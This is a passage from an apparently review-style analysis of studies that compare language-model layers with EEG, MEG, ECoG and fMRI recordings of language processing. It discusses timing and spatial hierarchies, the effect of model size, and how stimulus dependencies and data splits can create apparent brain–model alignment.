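Turco and Houghton (2024), in *Investigating the Timescales of Language Processing with EEG and Language Models*, compared GPT-2's static input embedding with its eighth layer. They didn't fit a separate regression at each lag. Their formula fits all the lags at once:

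r(t) = Σ over τ and i of w(τ, i) · s(t − τ, i)

where r(t) is the voltage at an electrode at time t, s(t − τ, i) is the i-th number of the embedding at a time τ earlier, and the w's are the weights. This suits continuous speech, because it treats the voltage at each moment as a sum of overlapping responses to several recent words, which separate regressions can't tell apart.

The weights for the input embedding were mostly negative, especially at long lags, while those for layer 8 had a stronger negative dip around 200 milliseconds and became positive after 600. Turco and Houghton take this as a sign that the deep layer represents how words combine, as well as the words themselves. Two layers are too few to show an order, though, and their weights don't divide neatly into early and late. The correlation between predicted and actual EEG was statistically significant but only 0.03, which leaves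 very little signal for comparing 12 or 48 layers.

Brennan, Figueiredo and Mora (2024), in *Comparing LLM layerwise activation with EEG dynamics during language comprehension with RSA*, tested their hypothesis that deeper layers match later brain responses throughout the model. Like Fodor's team, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA). They compared each of GPT-2's layers with the EEG patterns at 12 moments, from 100 milliseconds before a word began to one second after.

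A reliable match appeared in layer 6 from about 200 milliseconds, grew stronger up to layer 10 and then weakened. But the match lasted from about 200 to more than 800 milliseconds, and even the later layers matched well at early moments. Brennan and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that earlier layers generally correspond to earlier responses. They suggest that this reflects a real difference in design, since the brain sends signals up and down its hierarchy while GPT-2 sends them only forwards.

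In the EEG study, however, layers 6 and 7 peaked around 200 milliseconds and layer 10 around 500. Brennan and colleagues call this a hint of an order but add that analysing peaks is "notoriously noisy". The two studies that found a clear order had similarly broad curves, and they also based their main result on the position of the peaks. The EEG result therefore contradicts them less than its conclusion suggests. All three results are compatible with layers that match the brain over much the same stretch of time, with deeper layers matching best somewhat later.

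### Why the methods might disagree

The amount of data is one likely reason. Ten hours is 50 times as long as the audiobook chapter, and EEG is noisier than MEG. Adding people helps less than adding hours when each person's brain must be analyzed separately. But ten hours may be more than necessary. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* fitted encoding models to ten-hour MEG recordings and found that single sessions of about an hour gave scores comparable to those from the full set. The scores peaked around 300 milliseconds after a word began, in both MEG and ECoG.

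RSA may also have missed an order that a regression would detect. As with Fodor's sentences, it can miss information that makes up only a small part of an embedding, and the order in time may depend on such information. The EEG study's use of a small model may have contributed too, since the MEG order was weakest in small models.

In *Do Models Hear Like Us?*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used eight measures of similarity to compare 12 language models that accept audio with two sets of EEG recordings, one of them from people listening to the *Alice* chapter. On the *Alice* recordings, one version of the model Ultravox came last of the 12 on a rank-based form of RSA (0.138) and first on distance correlation (0.472), a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships. The best-matching layer also changed with the measure, so two teams could reach different conclusions about which layer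 fits best from the same data.

Yang and colleagues also found that the match was strongest between 250 and 500 milliseconds. They link this to the N400, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger for words that fit their context poorly. However, they cut the recordings into whole sentences, so these times seem to be measured from the start of the sentence. The N400 follows every word, so a peak in that window could reflect the response to the first word or two. It doesn't show whether the layers peak in order after each word.

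The rule for locating a peak can matter as much as the measure. Suppose a layer's scores, divided by their maximum, are as follows:

| Time after the word begins (ms) | 267 | 300 | 333 | 367 | 400 | 433 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Goldstein's rule takes the highest point, 400 milliseconds. Raugel's rule averages the five time points with scores of at least 0.95, which gives 333 milliseconds. If a little noise pushed the score at 300 milliseconds just above the one at 400, Goldstein's peak would move by 100 milliseconds, while Raugel's would stay the same. This makes Raugel's rule better suited to broad curves. Brennan's team had only one measurement every 100 milliseconds, so a smaller shift could easily disappear or look twice as large.

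Raugel's rule also has a weakness, because it depends on the shape of the curve. If a deep layer's curve stays high for longer after its peak, the average moves later even when the peak doesn't. Information about the next word could keep the curve high in this way.

### Reading instead of listening

Readers see a whole word at once, while listeners hear it over a few hundred milliseconds. Reading therefore makes the start of the brain's response easier to time, but it adds a visual response that speech doesn't have. In the MEG reading data of *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, the embeddings first predicted activity well in the visual cortex, 75 to 100 milliseconds after a word appeared. The paper attributes this to word length. Long words tend to be rare, embeddings contain information about rarity, and the visual cortex responds to how much is on the screen. In an analysis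 of reading, early layers could therefore peak first simply because they identify the word, and with it the number of letters.

Studies of reading behaviour offer a different kind of timing evidence. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used 15 datasets with several measures of how hard each word was to process. They applied a model's final output step to its inner layers, as if it had stopped there, which gives each layer its own forecast of the next word. From these forecasts they calculated surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is:

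surprisal at layer n = −log pₙ(word | preceding words)

where pₙ is the probability that layer n's forecast gives to the word. As *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) summarises the result, shallow layers did better for fast measures, such as how long a reader's eyes first rest on a word. Deeper layers did better for slower ones, including the N400. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) found a similar pattern when it used the embeddings themselves to predict eye movements. Early layers were best for a reader's first pass over a word and later layers for measures that include rereading.

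Surprisal is a single number, so a regression can't use it to identify the previous word. This makes the result harder to explain by a gradual shift from one word to another. But the evidence for an order in time is indirect. Eye movements and brain voltages differ in much more than speed, and a layer might suit one better for reasons unrelated to timing. One of the datasets reduces this problem because it contains eye movements and EEG recorded from the same readers at the same time. The method of reading out a layer matters too. *Probing for Reading Times* warns that differences between surprisal and raw embeddings may partly reflect what a linear regression can extract from each, rather than what the layers contain.

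In October 2026, Marquardt and colleagues published the most detailed layer-by-layer EEG study of reading so far. Their program identified words from half a second of EEG. The one participant read about 250,000 words, shown one at a time on a screen, during 51 hours of reading spread over 146 days. When all the candidate words came from the same passage, the right word was among the program's top ten guesses 11.8 percentage points more often than chance at the language model's first layer after the input embedding, and 7.6 points more often than chance at its last layer.

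Information about the passage, by contrast, increased toward the later layers. To measure it, Marquardt and colleagues replaced the program's guess for each word with its guess for another word from the same stretch of reading. These swapped guesses can't identify the word, but they can still favour candidates from the right passage. Their advantage over chance rose from 1.0 points at the input embedding to 7.2 at the last layer. This advantage came mostly from the text rather than from session effects such as electrode placement. Guesses taken from a nearby part of the text that the participant had read in a different session kept about three quarters of the same-session advantage.

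Half a second of EEG contains information about both a word and its context, with shallow layers better matching the word and deep layers its context. If a reader's brain identifies a word before relating it to the passage, shallow layers should match the EEG earlier than deep ones. The study can't show whether they do, because it used the same half-second window for every layer. Sliding a shorter window through the response would test the order directly. Researchers can also control the gap between displayed words, which they can't do with natural speech. If they showed the words 200 milliseconds further apart and the deep layers' peaks moved by the same amount, the next word would probably be the cause of those peaks.

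## Layers compared with places in the brain

Researchers who first proposed that language models and brains process language in the same order were comparing layers with places in the brain. They expected early layers to match areas near the auditory cortex and deeper layers to match areas further along. Researchers are still testing that idea, with mixed results.

### Two orders from the same scores

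An ECoG study that tries every layer at every lag ends up with a score R(g, n, t) for each region g, layer n and lag t. Goldstein's team stayed within one region and asked at which lag each layer scored highest. To compare layers with places, one asks instead which layer scores highest in each region:

best layer of g = the layer n with the highest R(g, n, t) at any lag t

The layers can have an order in time without an order in space, and the reverse. If layer 20 fit best in every region, but early layers always peaked at 100 milliseconds and late ones at 300, there would be an order in time but none in space. If layer 5 fit the temporal lobe best and layer 30 the frontal lobe, but all layers peaked at 100 milliseconds in the temporal lobe and at 300 in the frontal lobe, there would be an order in space but no order in time within either region.

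The podcast results for GPT-2 XL look more like the first brain, because the layer that best predicted brain activity did not get steadily deeper with distance from the auditory cortex. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that connections within a single area, such as the IFG, may serve the same function as the model's stack of layers. They also leave open the possibility that signals travelling between areas produce the sequence they saw within a single area.

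### Larger models, same recordings

*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* tested the order in space with many more models, but not with new patients. It used the same story, "Monkey in the Middle", and the same 1,339 electrodes, of which the same procedure with static GloVe embeddings selected 160. Its electrode counts in the mSTG, aSTG and temporal pole also match those of the Goldstein study, but it lists 45 electrodes in Broca's area and the Goldstein study lists 46 in the IFG. Goldstein is the last author. The paper gives the public podcast dataset as its source, which makes it more likely that the public release and the Goldstein recordings are nearly the same.

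This is a second analysis of the same brain recordings. It can show whether a result depends on the choice of model, but any chance quirk in the recordings would affect both studies.

The models come from four families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama 2) and have between 6 and 80 layers. Larger models predicted brain activity better up to about 7 billion parameters, where the improvement levelled off. In the published reviews of an earlier version, *Scale matters*, one reviewer thought the predictions might get worse above 13 billion. The team's explanation is that the largest models learn rare patterns of language, and half an hour of speech contains too few examples of them.

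The layer-by-layer analysis focused on four GPT-Neo models trained on the same text, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 20 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the layer that best fitted brain activity was about three quarters of the way through. In the largest, the best-fitting layer for most electrodes was in the first quarter. In the other model families, the best layer also came relatively earlier as model size increased, but at different rates.

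This sounds like a big change, but it is mostly a change in the denominator. The smallest model has 12 layers and the largest has 44:

0.75 × 12 = 9  and  0.25 × 44 = 11

The layer that best fits the brain is around the ninth in the small model and usually no later than the eleventh in the large one. The team likewise concludes that larger models need about as many layers as small ones to build the representations that fit the brain, and the additional layers come afterwards.

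The regions differed most clearly in the smallest model, where electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus preferred earlier layers than those in the IFG. The 1.3-billion model showed a similar trend and the 2.7-billion model showed part of it. The largest model didn't show it until the team kept only the electrodes whose best layer was in the first half of the model:

| Region | Average best layer, 20-billion model (first half only) | Approximate layer out of 44 | Peak lag, 125-million model |
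|---|---|---|---|
| mSTG | 21.9% of depth | 10 | −25 ms |
| aSTG | 29.7% | 13 | 225 ms |
| BA45 (Broca's area) | 30.2% | 13 | about 350 ms |
| Temporal pole | 31.1% | 14 | about 350 ms |
| BA44 (Broca's area) | 37.0% | 16 | about 350 ms |

The difference between the mSTG and BA44 is probably real, because it is larger than the standard deviation in either region. The three regions in between are within 1.5 percentage points of one another, with standard deviations of 16 to 18, so their order is not informative. Dropping the electrodes that preferred late layers is hard to justify in a study of which layers electrodes prefer. Selecting electrodes with GloVe may also have left out some that prefer deep layers.

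The peak lags hardly changed with model size. In both the smallest and largest models, the mSTG peaked first, then the aSTG, then the temporal pole and Broca's area. A layer three quarters of the way through a small model and one less than a quarter of the way through a large model can match the brain at the same moment. A given percentage of depth therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed time, and what the layer contains seems to matter more.

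The study also took each word's embeddings from the position of the word itself, whereas Goldstein's team took them from the word before. That allows a rough check of the previous-word explanation. If the best layers mostly describe the current word, Broca's area responds to a word about 350 milliseconds after it begins. Words in the podcast start 360 milliseconds apart on average, so information about the preceding word should fit best at

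350 − 360 = −10 milliseconds

Goldstein's early layers did peak near the start of the word in the IFG, and the average over all layers was about 155 milliseconds, between the two values. So the explanation does well there. It does badly in the mSTG, where the same subtraction gives −385 milliseconds for the preceding word and −25 for the current one, yet the layers' peaks were close together for predicted words. (The two studies used different sets of words as well as different models, so none of these figures is exact.)

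### Distance from the auditory cortex

The best evidence for an order in space comes from an older study of different patients. In *Contextual Feature Extraction Hierarchies Converge in Large Language Models and the Brain*, Mischler, Li and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity from eight neurosurgical patients as they listened to 20 to 30 minutes of stories and dialogue. They analysed 707 electrodes, chosen because they responded more to speech than to silence rather than for their fit to word embeddings. The 12 language models in the study all had about 7 billion parameters but scored differently on tests of reading comprehension and common sense.

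They averaged each electrode's high-gamma activity over 100 milliseconds around the middle of a word, so the study has no lags to compare. Instead they measured each electrode's distance from the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, and grouped the electrodes into bands 10 millimetres wide. For each band b they calculated the centre of mass of the scores across the layers:

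C(b) = Σ n · s(b, n) / Σ s(b, n)

where s(b, n) is the average score of layer n in that band, after rescaling each electrode's scores to run from 0 to 1. A model's "alignment" is the correlation between C(b) and the distance of the band. It is high if the centre of mass moves steadily deeper with distance.

The best-fitting layer was generally deeper at electrodes further from the auditory cortex. Models that did better on the language tests had higher alignment (r = 0.79 across the 12 models), and the correlation was almost the same in both halves of the patient group. The correlation rose to 0.89 when the team ordered the electrodes by response speed instead of location. That check matters because distance is a crude measure of processing order. Some recordings suggest that parts of the auditory cortex process speech in parallel.

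Like the lag-layer correlation, this alignment score does not measure the size of the shift. If the centre of mass were 16, 16.5, 17 and 17.5 in four successive bands, the alignment would be a perfect 1, although the total shift would be only 1.5 layers out of 32. The study is better evidence that the centre of mass shifts in a consistent direction across bands than that particular layers correspond to particular regions.

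The best layer also came earlier in better models (r = −0.81). All 12 models were about the same size, so size alone can't explain why the best layer's position varies. Mischler's study is consistent with the GPT-Neo results, because the larger GPT-Neo models are also better at predicting text.

The two studies disagree about the order in space. It was clearer in better models in Mischler's data, but clearer in smaller models in the podcast recordings. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025), which compared 14 models with fMRI recordings sentence by sentence, agrees with Mischler's result, reporting more brain-like hierarchies in models that perform better. The different measures could account for some of the disagreement. A centre of mass uses every layer's score and can detect a slight shift toward earlier or later layers, while a single best layer can't show much when most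 electrodes' best layers fall in the first quarter of the model. Applying Mischler's centre-of-mass measure to the GPT-Neo scores would test this explanation.

Mischler and colleagues also limited how much preceding text the models could use. A model's test performance was significantly linked to its alignment with the brain only when it had at least 50 tokens, or about 43 words, of context. Giving the models their full context improved the fit more in the IFG than in the superior temporal gyrus or the area around the primary auditory cortex. This is perhaps the study's most secure result about brain regions, because it doesn't depend on picking a best layer.

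Mesgarani, the senior author of the 2024 study, has since compared speech-recognition networks, which process sound, with recordings from the auditory cortex of 15 epilepsy patients. Columbia University summarized the result in its headline, *Human brain and AI speech recognition decode speech in similar step-by-step stages*. The networks were also recurrent, which makes them closer to the kind of architecture Goldstein's team thinks may suit a patch of cortex.

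### What fMRI adds

Because fMRI covers the whole brain, it should be good at detecting a spatial order, but the largest recent test found none. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They divided the brain into 416 regions and predicted each region's activity from the 12 layers of a multilingual version of BERT.

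Most pairs of layers scored about the same in most regions. The embeddings changed steadily with depth, so the similar scores can't come from layers that were nearly identical. The best layer also didn't change from region to region in any sensible order. Early layers did best in part of the superior temporal gyrus for Mandarin, in frontal regions for English and in the visual areas at the back of the brain for French.

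When the researchers resampled the participants thousands of times, the preferred layers agreed with the original ones in roughly 90% of cases within each language, so the preferences weren't simply noise from a few listeners. But the regions with stable preferences in one language were not the ones with stable preferences in another (the correlations were between 0.001 and 0.022). If the preferences reflected a general route for language through the cortex, they should have carried over from one language to another. They may instead reflect something particular to each set of recordings, such as the narrator, the translation or, for French, a different scanner.

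Some features of the design made an order harder to find. The models had only the current sentence as context, 15 words on average, which is about a third of the amount at which Mischler's link became significant. BERT also showed no reliable order in time in the MEG recordings. To check whether the architecture was responsible, Yang and colleagues repeated the English analysis with GPT-2 and Mistral, which process text from left to right. Mistral's layers differed more than BERT's in a limited set of regions, but neither model showed a simple progression. The average scores were also very low, at most 0.038 in any of the brain's large networks, which leaves little room for differences between layers.

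Yang and colleagues point out that studies define "hierarchy" differently. Some compare a model's input embedding with one deeper layer, some find the best layer for each region, and some relate the layers to distance from sensory cortex. These methods can give different results for the same brain. Suppose layer 8 fits both the superior temporal gyrus (STG) and the IFG best, but improves on the input embedding by 10% in the STG and 50% in the IFG. A study that compares layer 8 with the input embedding will find a hierarchy because the improvement is larger in the IFG, but a study that compares best layers won't find one because both regions have the same best layer.

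Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) did find the expected order in *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing*, which analysed fMRI recordings of four people watching films. Their main models, Qwen-2.5-Omni and DATE, have 36 layers and process video and sound. Early layers fitted early visual and auditory cortex best. Middle-to-late layers fitted higher visual areas and the posterior temporal lobe, and the deepest layers fitted the IFG and the anterior temporal lobe.

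The models' input probably explains much of the contrast with Yang's results. The films gave them images and sound, so their early layers, unlike a text model's, can contain information that sensory cortex responds to. Oota and colleagues also obtained the embeddings in an unusual way. They gave the model a clip of 3 to 24 seconds with an instruction, such as to summarise the story, and averaged the embeddings over the text it generated. With these embeddings, the last layer fitted best overall, whereas middle layers fit best in most studies of single words. Deep layers fitted the IFG in these data and layer 22 of GPT-2 XL fitted it in the podcast, but the two results don't conflict because the embeddings describe very different things.

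The best clip length also varied by brain region. It was 6 seconds for the posterior temporal lobe, 12 for the anterior temporal lobe, and 18 to 24 for areas involved in following a whole story. This resembles the hierarchy that Lerner's team found with scrambled stories, though neither hierarchy measures lag.

### Several levels in a patch 3 millimetres wide

Recordings from much smaller electrodes suggest that the levels of language can share an area, at least in people who are trying to speak. A sequence within one area would be surprising if each level had its own. In *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from two people with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the ability to move. The recordings came from eight implanted arrays, each 3.2 millimetres square with 64 microelectrodes that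 pick up the firing of single neurons or small groups. Six were in the motor cortex and areas next to it, and two were in Broca's area.

The participants saw a sentence on a screen, waited for a signal and then tried to say it. They attempted about 20,400 sentences, containing 121,000 words and 394,000 phonemes. The researchers represented each phoneme by its identity, and each syllable and word by a static embedding. They then tested how well neural activity matched each representation.

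The researchers found information about phonemes, syllables and words mixed together. They had expected separate regions, with words in Broca's area and phonemes in the motor cortex. In a typical array, about nine of the ten best electrodes carried information about all three. Arrays that were better for decoding phonemes also tended to be better for decoding words (R² = 0.58 across the eight arrays).

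Some of this overlap is hard to avoid, because an electrode with a clean signal will tend to do well at every level. The levels are also nested, as the researchers acknowledge. A word consists of particular phonemes, so anything that identifies the phonemes helps to identify the word. The researchers argue that the word signal is more than a sum of phoneme signals, because words became decodable well before their phonemes did. That is a good argument for some separate information about words, but the participants had just read the sentence, and word decoding had an early peak when the sentence appeared on the screen.

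The timing result is more relevant to the Goldstein study. The researchers trained a decoder on the activity at one moment and tested it at others. A decoder trained one second before a phoneme's onset could not identify the phoneme one second after onset, although other decoders still could. The pattern of activity for a given phoneme, syllable or word therefore changes while the patch keeps the information. A single pattern remained usable for about 1.0 seconds for phonemes, 1.6 for syllables and 2.5 for words. All eight arrays showed such changes, including the two in Broca's area.

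So a very small piece of cortex can represent one word in different ways in succession. The interpretation Goldstein's team prefers requires something like this, and an ordinary ECoG electrode can't show it because it sums the activity of all the neurons beneath it. But Gadonneix and colleagues didn't compare the patterns with the layers of a language model, and they used embeddings that were the same for a word in every context. The later patterns might contain more context than the earlier ones, or just the same information in another form. The researchers compare the changing code to the way a transformer marks each word's position, which would keep neighbouring words distinct without adding to their meaning.

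The overlap was also weakest in Broca's area, where it would help the podcast study most. Decoding in the motor cortex rose by more than 125% at its peak. In the upper array in Broca's area, it rose by 29% for words and 23% for phonemes, and the increase for phonemes was not statistically significant.

Speaking is a poor guide to listening because a speaker turns a sentence into movements, while a listener works out a sentence from sound. In the recordings of everyday conversation, language embeddings matched brain activity earlier than speech embeddings did when patients spoke, and later when they listened. A region could hold several levels while planning speech and only one while hearing it. The attempted speech was also slow, averaging 618 milliseconds a word, so patterns that lasted a second or more may not last as long when someone hears three words a second. Recording with this kind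 of array while people listen to a story would test the question directly.

### Places and moments side by side

The evidence from timing and location broadly agrees. Regions further from the auditory cortex tend to match language models later after a word begins, and they benefit more from context. In Mischler's study, ordering the electrodes by response time gave much the same result as ordering them by distance. Someone who looked only at averages over large parts of the brain could easily conclude that response time and distance describe the same hierarchy.

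The match does not hold for individual regions. The temporal pole had the widest spread of peaks in time, but the best layers for BA44 were the deepest in the table above. The best layers for BA44 and BA45 differed by about seven percentage points, although Goldstein's team found almost identical average lags in the two regions. The mSTG fits the early end of the order in space, but it showed no order in time for predicted words.

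Model size also affects the two orders differently. Raugel and colleagues found that the order in time became clearer in larger models in MEG recordings. In the podcast recordings, the order in space became weaker as models grew. These results come from different people and different models, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it would be odd if both orders came from a single match between the depth of a model and the depth of the brain.

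The podcast recordings could provide a cleaner comparison. *Larger language models* already calculated scores for every layer of the GPT-Neo models at all 161 lags, so researchers could use them to compute the lag-layer correlation in each region and see how it changes from 125 million parameters to 20 billion. If deeper layers still peaked later in the largest model, on the same electrodes where the best layers no longer follow the route through the brain, the order in time would need a separate explanation.

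## The same analysis on systems that cannot predict words

Part of the order in time may come from the speech rather than the brain. Neighbouring words carry information about each other, and a regression can use that information whatever signal it is fitted to. Researchers first debated this in response to an earlier claim by Goldstein's team that a listener's brain contains information about a word before the listener hears it.

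### The claim of 2022

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) used the same podcast, 160 electrodes and lags as the later layer study, but with static GloVe embeddings. The scores peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began but were already above chance 800 milliseconds before it. The team concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, constantly predicts the next word.

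People can predict many words of this story when asked. The team had groups of 50 volunteers guess every word of the transcript, and on average 28% of the guesses were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The share of volunteers who guessed a word correctly correlated at 0.79 with GPT-2's estimate of how predictable the word was. But the patients only listened to the story, so the claim that brains predict words spontaneously depends on the electrode recordings.

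The team knew that links between neighbouring words might explain the result, so they tried several controls. They removed from each GloVe embedding what it shared with the previous word's embedding. They also replaced GloVe with arbitrary embeddings, which give each word a set of random numbers with no information about meaning or grammar, and then left out word pairs that occurred more than once. The embeddings still predicted brain activity before the word began.

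Goldstein and colleagues' most persuasive control used words that GPT-2 had guessed wrong. Brain activity matched the embedding of GPT-2's wrong guess before such a word began, and matched the word actually spoken afterward. They wrote that this "unequivocally" separates prediction from comprehension.

### How "Holmes" gives away "Sherlock"

Suppose a brain never predicts anything and responds only to the word it is hearing. At one electrode, "Sherlock" produces a response of 5, "Mr" a response of 2 and the average word a response of 1. In the story, 60% of the occurrences of "Holmes" follow "Sherlock" and the other 40% follow "Mr". The average activity just before "Holmes" is then

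0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8

which is nearly four times the response to an average word. A regression that receives only the embedding of "Holmes" will predict high activity just before "Holmes", and it will be right, although this brain anticipated nothing.

Such links are called stimulus dependencies. Schönmann and colleagues give "Sherlock Holmes" as an example of two words that simply occur together. The words in "pine tree" are linked by meaning, and those in "he goes" by grammar, since both mark the third person singular.

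In the simplest case, where one number describes each word, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. If a word's number has a correlation of ρ with the previous word's number, and the previous word's number has a correlation of r with the brain's response to that previous word, then

correlation of a word with activity before it = ρ × r

With ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.3, the product ρr is 0.12. ρ tends to be higher for words that are more predictable from their context, so even a brain that predicts nothing should seem to anticipate predictable words better than surprising ones.

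The same reasoning weakens the control that uses GPT-2's wrong guesses. GPT-2 bases its guess on the preceding words, so the guess is closely linked to them. If the text reads "Sherlock smiled" and GPT-2 guessed "Holmes", then "Holmes" is a better clue to "Sherlock" than "smiled" is. The embedding of the guess should therefore match brain activity before the word better than the embedding of the actual word does, whether or not the brain predicts anything.

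### Replacing the brain with words and with sound

Schönmann's team first checked that MEG shows both supposed signs of prediction. The first is that a word's embedding predicts brain activity before the word begins, and the second is that it does so better for predictable words. They used ten-hour recordings of people listening to Sherlock Holmes stories, apparently the ones Raugel's team analysed. Both signs appeared in all three listeners. Before the word began, scores were 17%, 25% and 46% higher for predictable words, although the differences in correlation were tiny (0.004, 0.006 and 0.011). Even arbitrary embeddings predicted activity before the word.

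The team then ran the same analysis on passive control systems, which carry the speech but can't predict it. For one of these, they replaced the brain activity at each moment with the embedding of the word being spoken. If every word in "You know my methods, Watson" lasts 500 milliseconds and time is counted from the start of "methods", the embedding of "You" fills the slots from −1,500 to −1,000 milliseconds, "know" fills those from −1,000 to −500, and "my" fills those from −500 to 0. The regression then predicts those embeddings from the embedding of "methods".

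The analysis predicted earlier words from later ones, and it did better when the later word was predictable. This result proves little for GPT-2's embeddings, because GPT-2 does predict words. But GloVe's embeddings gave both results too, and even arbitrary embeddings, which record only a word's identity, predicted earlier words above chance.

The other control system was the sound of the words. The team described each word's sound with nine numbers, its energy in eight frequency bands and its overall loudness. They then used a later word's embedding to predict the sound of earlier words. Both signs of prediction appeared again in natural speech. They also appeared in the sound of "Monkey in the Middle", the podcast behind the original claim.

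A third set of recordings lacked one of the signs. In MEG data from 27 people who heard computer-generated speech, embeddings predicted brain activity before a word, but no better for predictable words than for unpredictable ones. The same analysis of the sound showed no advantage for predictable words either. Schönmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the brain results follow the structure of the stimulus. The argument is good but not decisive, because each of these people heard less than a tenth as many words as each Sherlock Holmes listener, and the team used a cruder description of the sound.

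### Why the corrections fail

Repeated pairs such as "Sherlock Holmes" do not fully explain why arbitrary embeddings predict the sound before a word. The embeddings still predicted it when only the first occurrence of each pair was kept, which cut the Sherlock Holmes data from 85,719 words to 43,670 and the podcast from 5,136 to 4,110.

One reason is that a regression can learn from word pairs that never repeat. For example, "in the", "on the" and "of the" might each occur only once, but "the" follows a short word in all three, so the regression can learn that the word before "the" tends to be short.

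Residualising is a more thorough correction. It uses a linear regression to work out what the previous word's embedding reveals about the current one, and subtracts it:

x′(w) = x(w) − B · x(w − 1)

where x(w) is the embedding of word w, x(w − 1) is the embedding of the word before, and B is a table of fitted weights. After this step, the team could no longer predict earlier embeddings from later ones. But the corrected embeddings still predicted the *sound* of earlier words, and in natural speech they still did so better when the later word was predictable.

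The subtraction removes only what a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous word's embedding can capture, and the sound of "Sherlock" is not such a sum. As long as the corrected embedding of "Holmes" still identifies the word, a regression can relearn that a certain sound tends to come before it. The same is true of any brain response that isn't a weighted sum of those numbers. Goldstein's team used a narrower version of this correction in 2022, so their result surviving it doesn't show that the brain was predicting.

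### What the reviewers objected to

In the reviews published by *eLife*, one reviewer asked whether prediction really differs from sensitivity to stimulus dependencies, since people learn the statistics of language too. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a recording of speech contains all of these dependencies but generates no expectations. A method that finds "prediction" in the recording therefore can't distinguish prediction from sensitivity to dependencies.

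Another reviewer pointed out that the study shows dependencies can produce the two signs, but not that they fully explain them in the brain. The team agreed. It aimed to examine what counts as evidence, not to settle whether the brain predicts, and it notes that a large body of other work suggests the brain does. It proposes that future studies count early brain activity as evidence of prediction only if that activity contains more information about the coming word than a passive system does. In the podcast, the sound gave higher correlations than those published for the brain.

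This standard may be too strict if it compares raw correlations. Brain recordings contain noise that an audio file doesn't, so a brain that predicts words could still score below the sound. The team concedes that MEG is noisy and that recordings from electrodes on the brain might pass the test. One could also divide each curve by its peak and check whether the brain's scores before a word are unusually high relative to its scores afterwards.

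The same problem occurs outside language. *No evidence of neural feature-specific pre-activation* reanalysed an MEG study that had seemed to decode tones before people heard them. The most likely next tone was close in pitch to the previous one, so a decoder could decode the next tone better than chance from the response to the previous tone alone.

### A different code before and after the word

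*Reassessing prediction in the brain* addressed the same question more directly, using the Sherlock Holmes and public podcast recordings. If the brain activates a word in advance, the pattern of activity before the word should resemble the pattern after it. To check this, the researchers fitted regression weights at one lag and tested them at others, a method called temporal generalisation.

The weights fitted to activity 300 milliseconds after a word began, where the match was best, could predict activity before the word only in a narrow window just ahead of it. The researchers then removed from the earlier activity everything they could predict from the later activity. This eliminated the small overlap, but separately fitted weights still predicted activity before the word about as well as they had without the removal.

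We would expect this from stimulus dependencies. The weights have to turn the embedding of "Holmes" into a response to "Sherlock" before "Holmes", and into a response to "Holmes" afterwards, so there is no reason for the two sets of weights to be alike.

The researchers also added the next word's embedding to a regression that already had the current word's. The predictions did not improve until about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, when listeners were typically starting to hear the next one. The same was true of the podcast electrodes in the IFG. So the next word's embedding predicts early activity when used alone, but does not improve that prediction once the regression includes the current word's embedding.

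In 2022, Goldstein's team had reported the opposite for the podcast. Adding a word's arbitrary embedding to the previous word's improved predictions of brain activity from before the word began. The results may differ because an arbitrary embedding, made of fifty random numbers, describes the previous word poorly, so the next word can still help narrow down what it was.

Both *eLife* studies conclude that a match before a word begins is not good evidence that the brain has activated the word. They differ over what is left after correcting the embeddings. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* removed the influence of the eight preceding words, about two seconds of speech, and found the early match largely unchanged. The researchers concluded that correlations between neighbouring embeddings could not account for it. Schönmann's results imply that this correction could not have worked, because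 a regression can relearn the dependencies from the brain signal. When a reviewer made a similar point, the researchers replied that the remaining dependencies might explain the remaining match, which leaves little disagreement between the two studies.

Other objections are still open. One reviewer argued that the brain could store a prediction in a different form from its response to the word itself, perhaps as a set of probabilities. The researchers answered that the next word's embedding should then have improved the predictions of brain activity before people heard the word, as long as a linear regression could read the form the brain used. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover forms that a linear regression can't read.

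Another reviewer doubted the claim that earlier words remain active in the brain, since listeners often recognise a word only as it ends. The researchers replied that the word two places back also improved the predictions. They have promised to add significance tests and to give the language model contexts longer than the original 50 tokens. The two studies are less independent than they look, because they share the Sherlock Holmes recordings and both teams include researchers from the Donders Institute in Nijmegen.

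### Good scores from very simple information

Stimulus dependencies affect *when* an embedding seems to match the brain. A separate line of criticism concerns how good the match is. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) began it by criticizing over-reliance on "brain scores", the correlations that encoding models produce. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, then re-examined three datasets behind an influential comparison of 43 language models. The datasets contain fMRI recordings of people reading short passages, fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, and electrode recordings of people reading single sentences.

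A model's score depends heavily on how researchers choose the held-out data. Brain activity drifts slowly, so two sentences from the same passage produce similar recordings partly because they are close in time. If researchers split sentences into training and test sets at random, most test sentences will have close neighbours in the training set. A model can then score well just by representing neighbouring sentences similarly.

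Hadidi's team built a model that contains no language. It represents nearby moments as similar and different passages as unrelated. With random splits, it did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. It accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained in the passages, over 50% in the sentences and nearly 100% in the stories. When the team held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, the model's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed well above zero.

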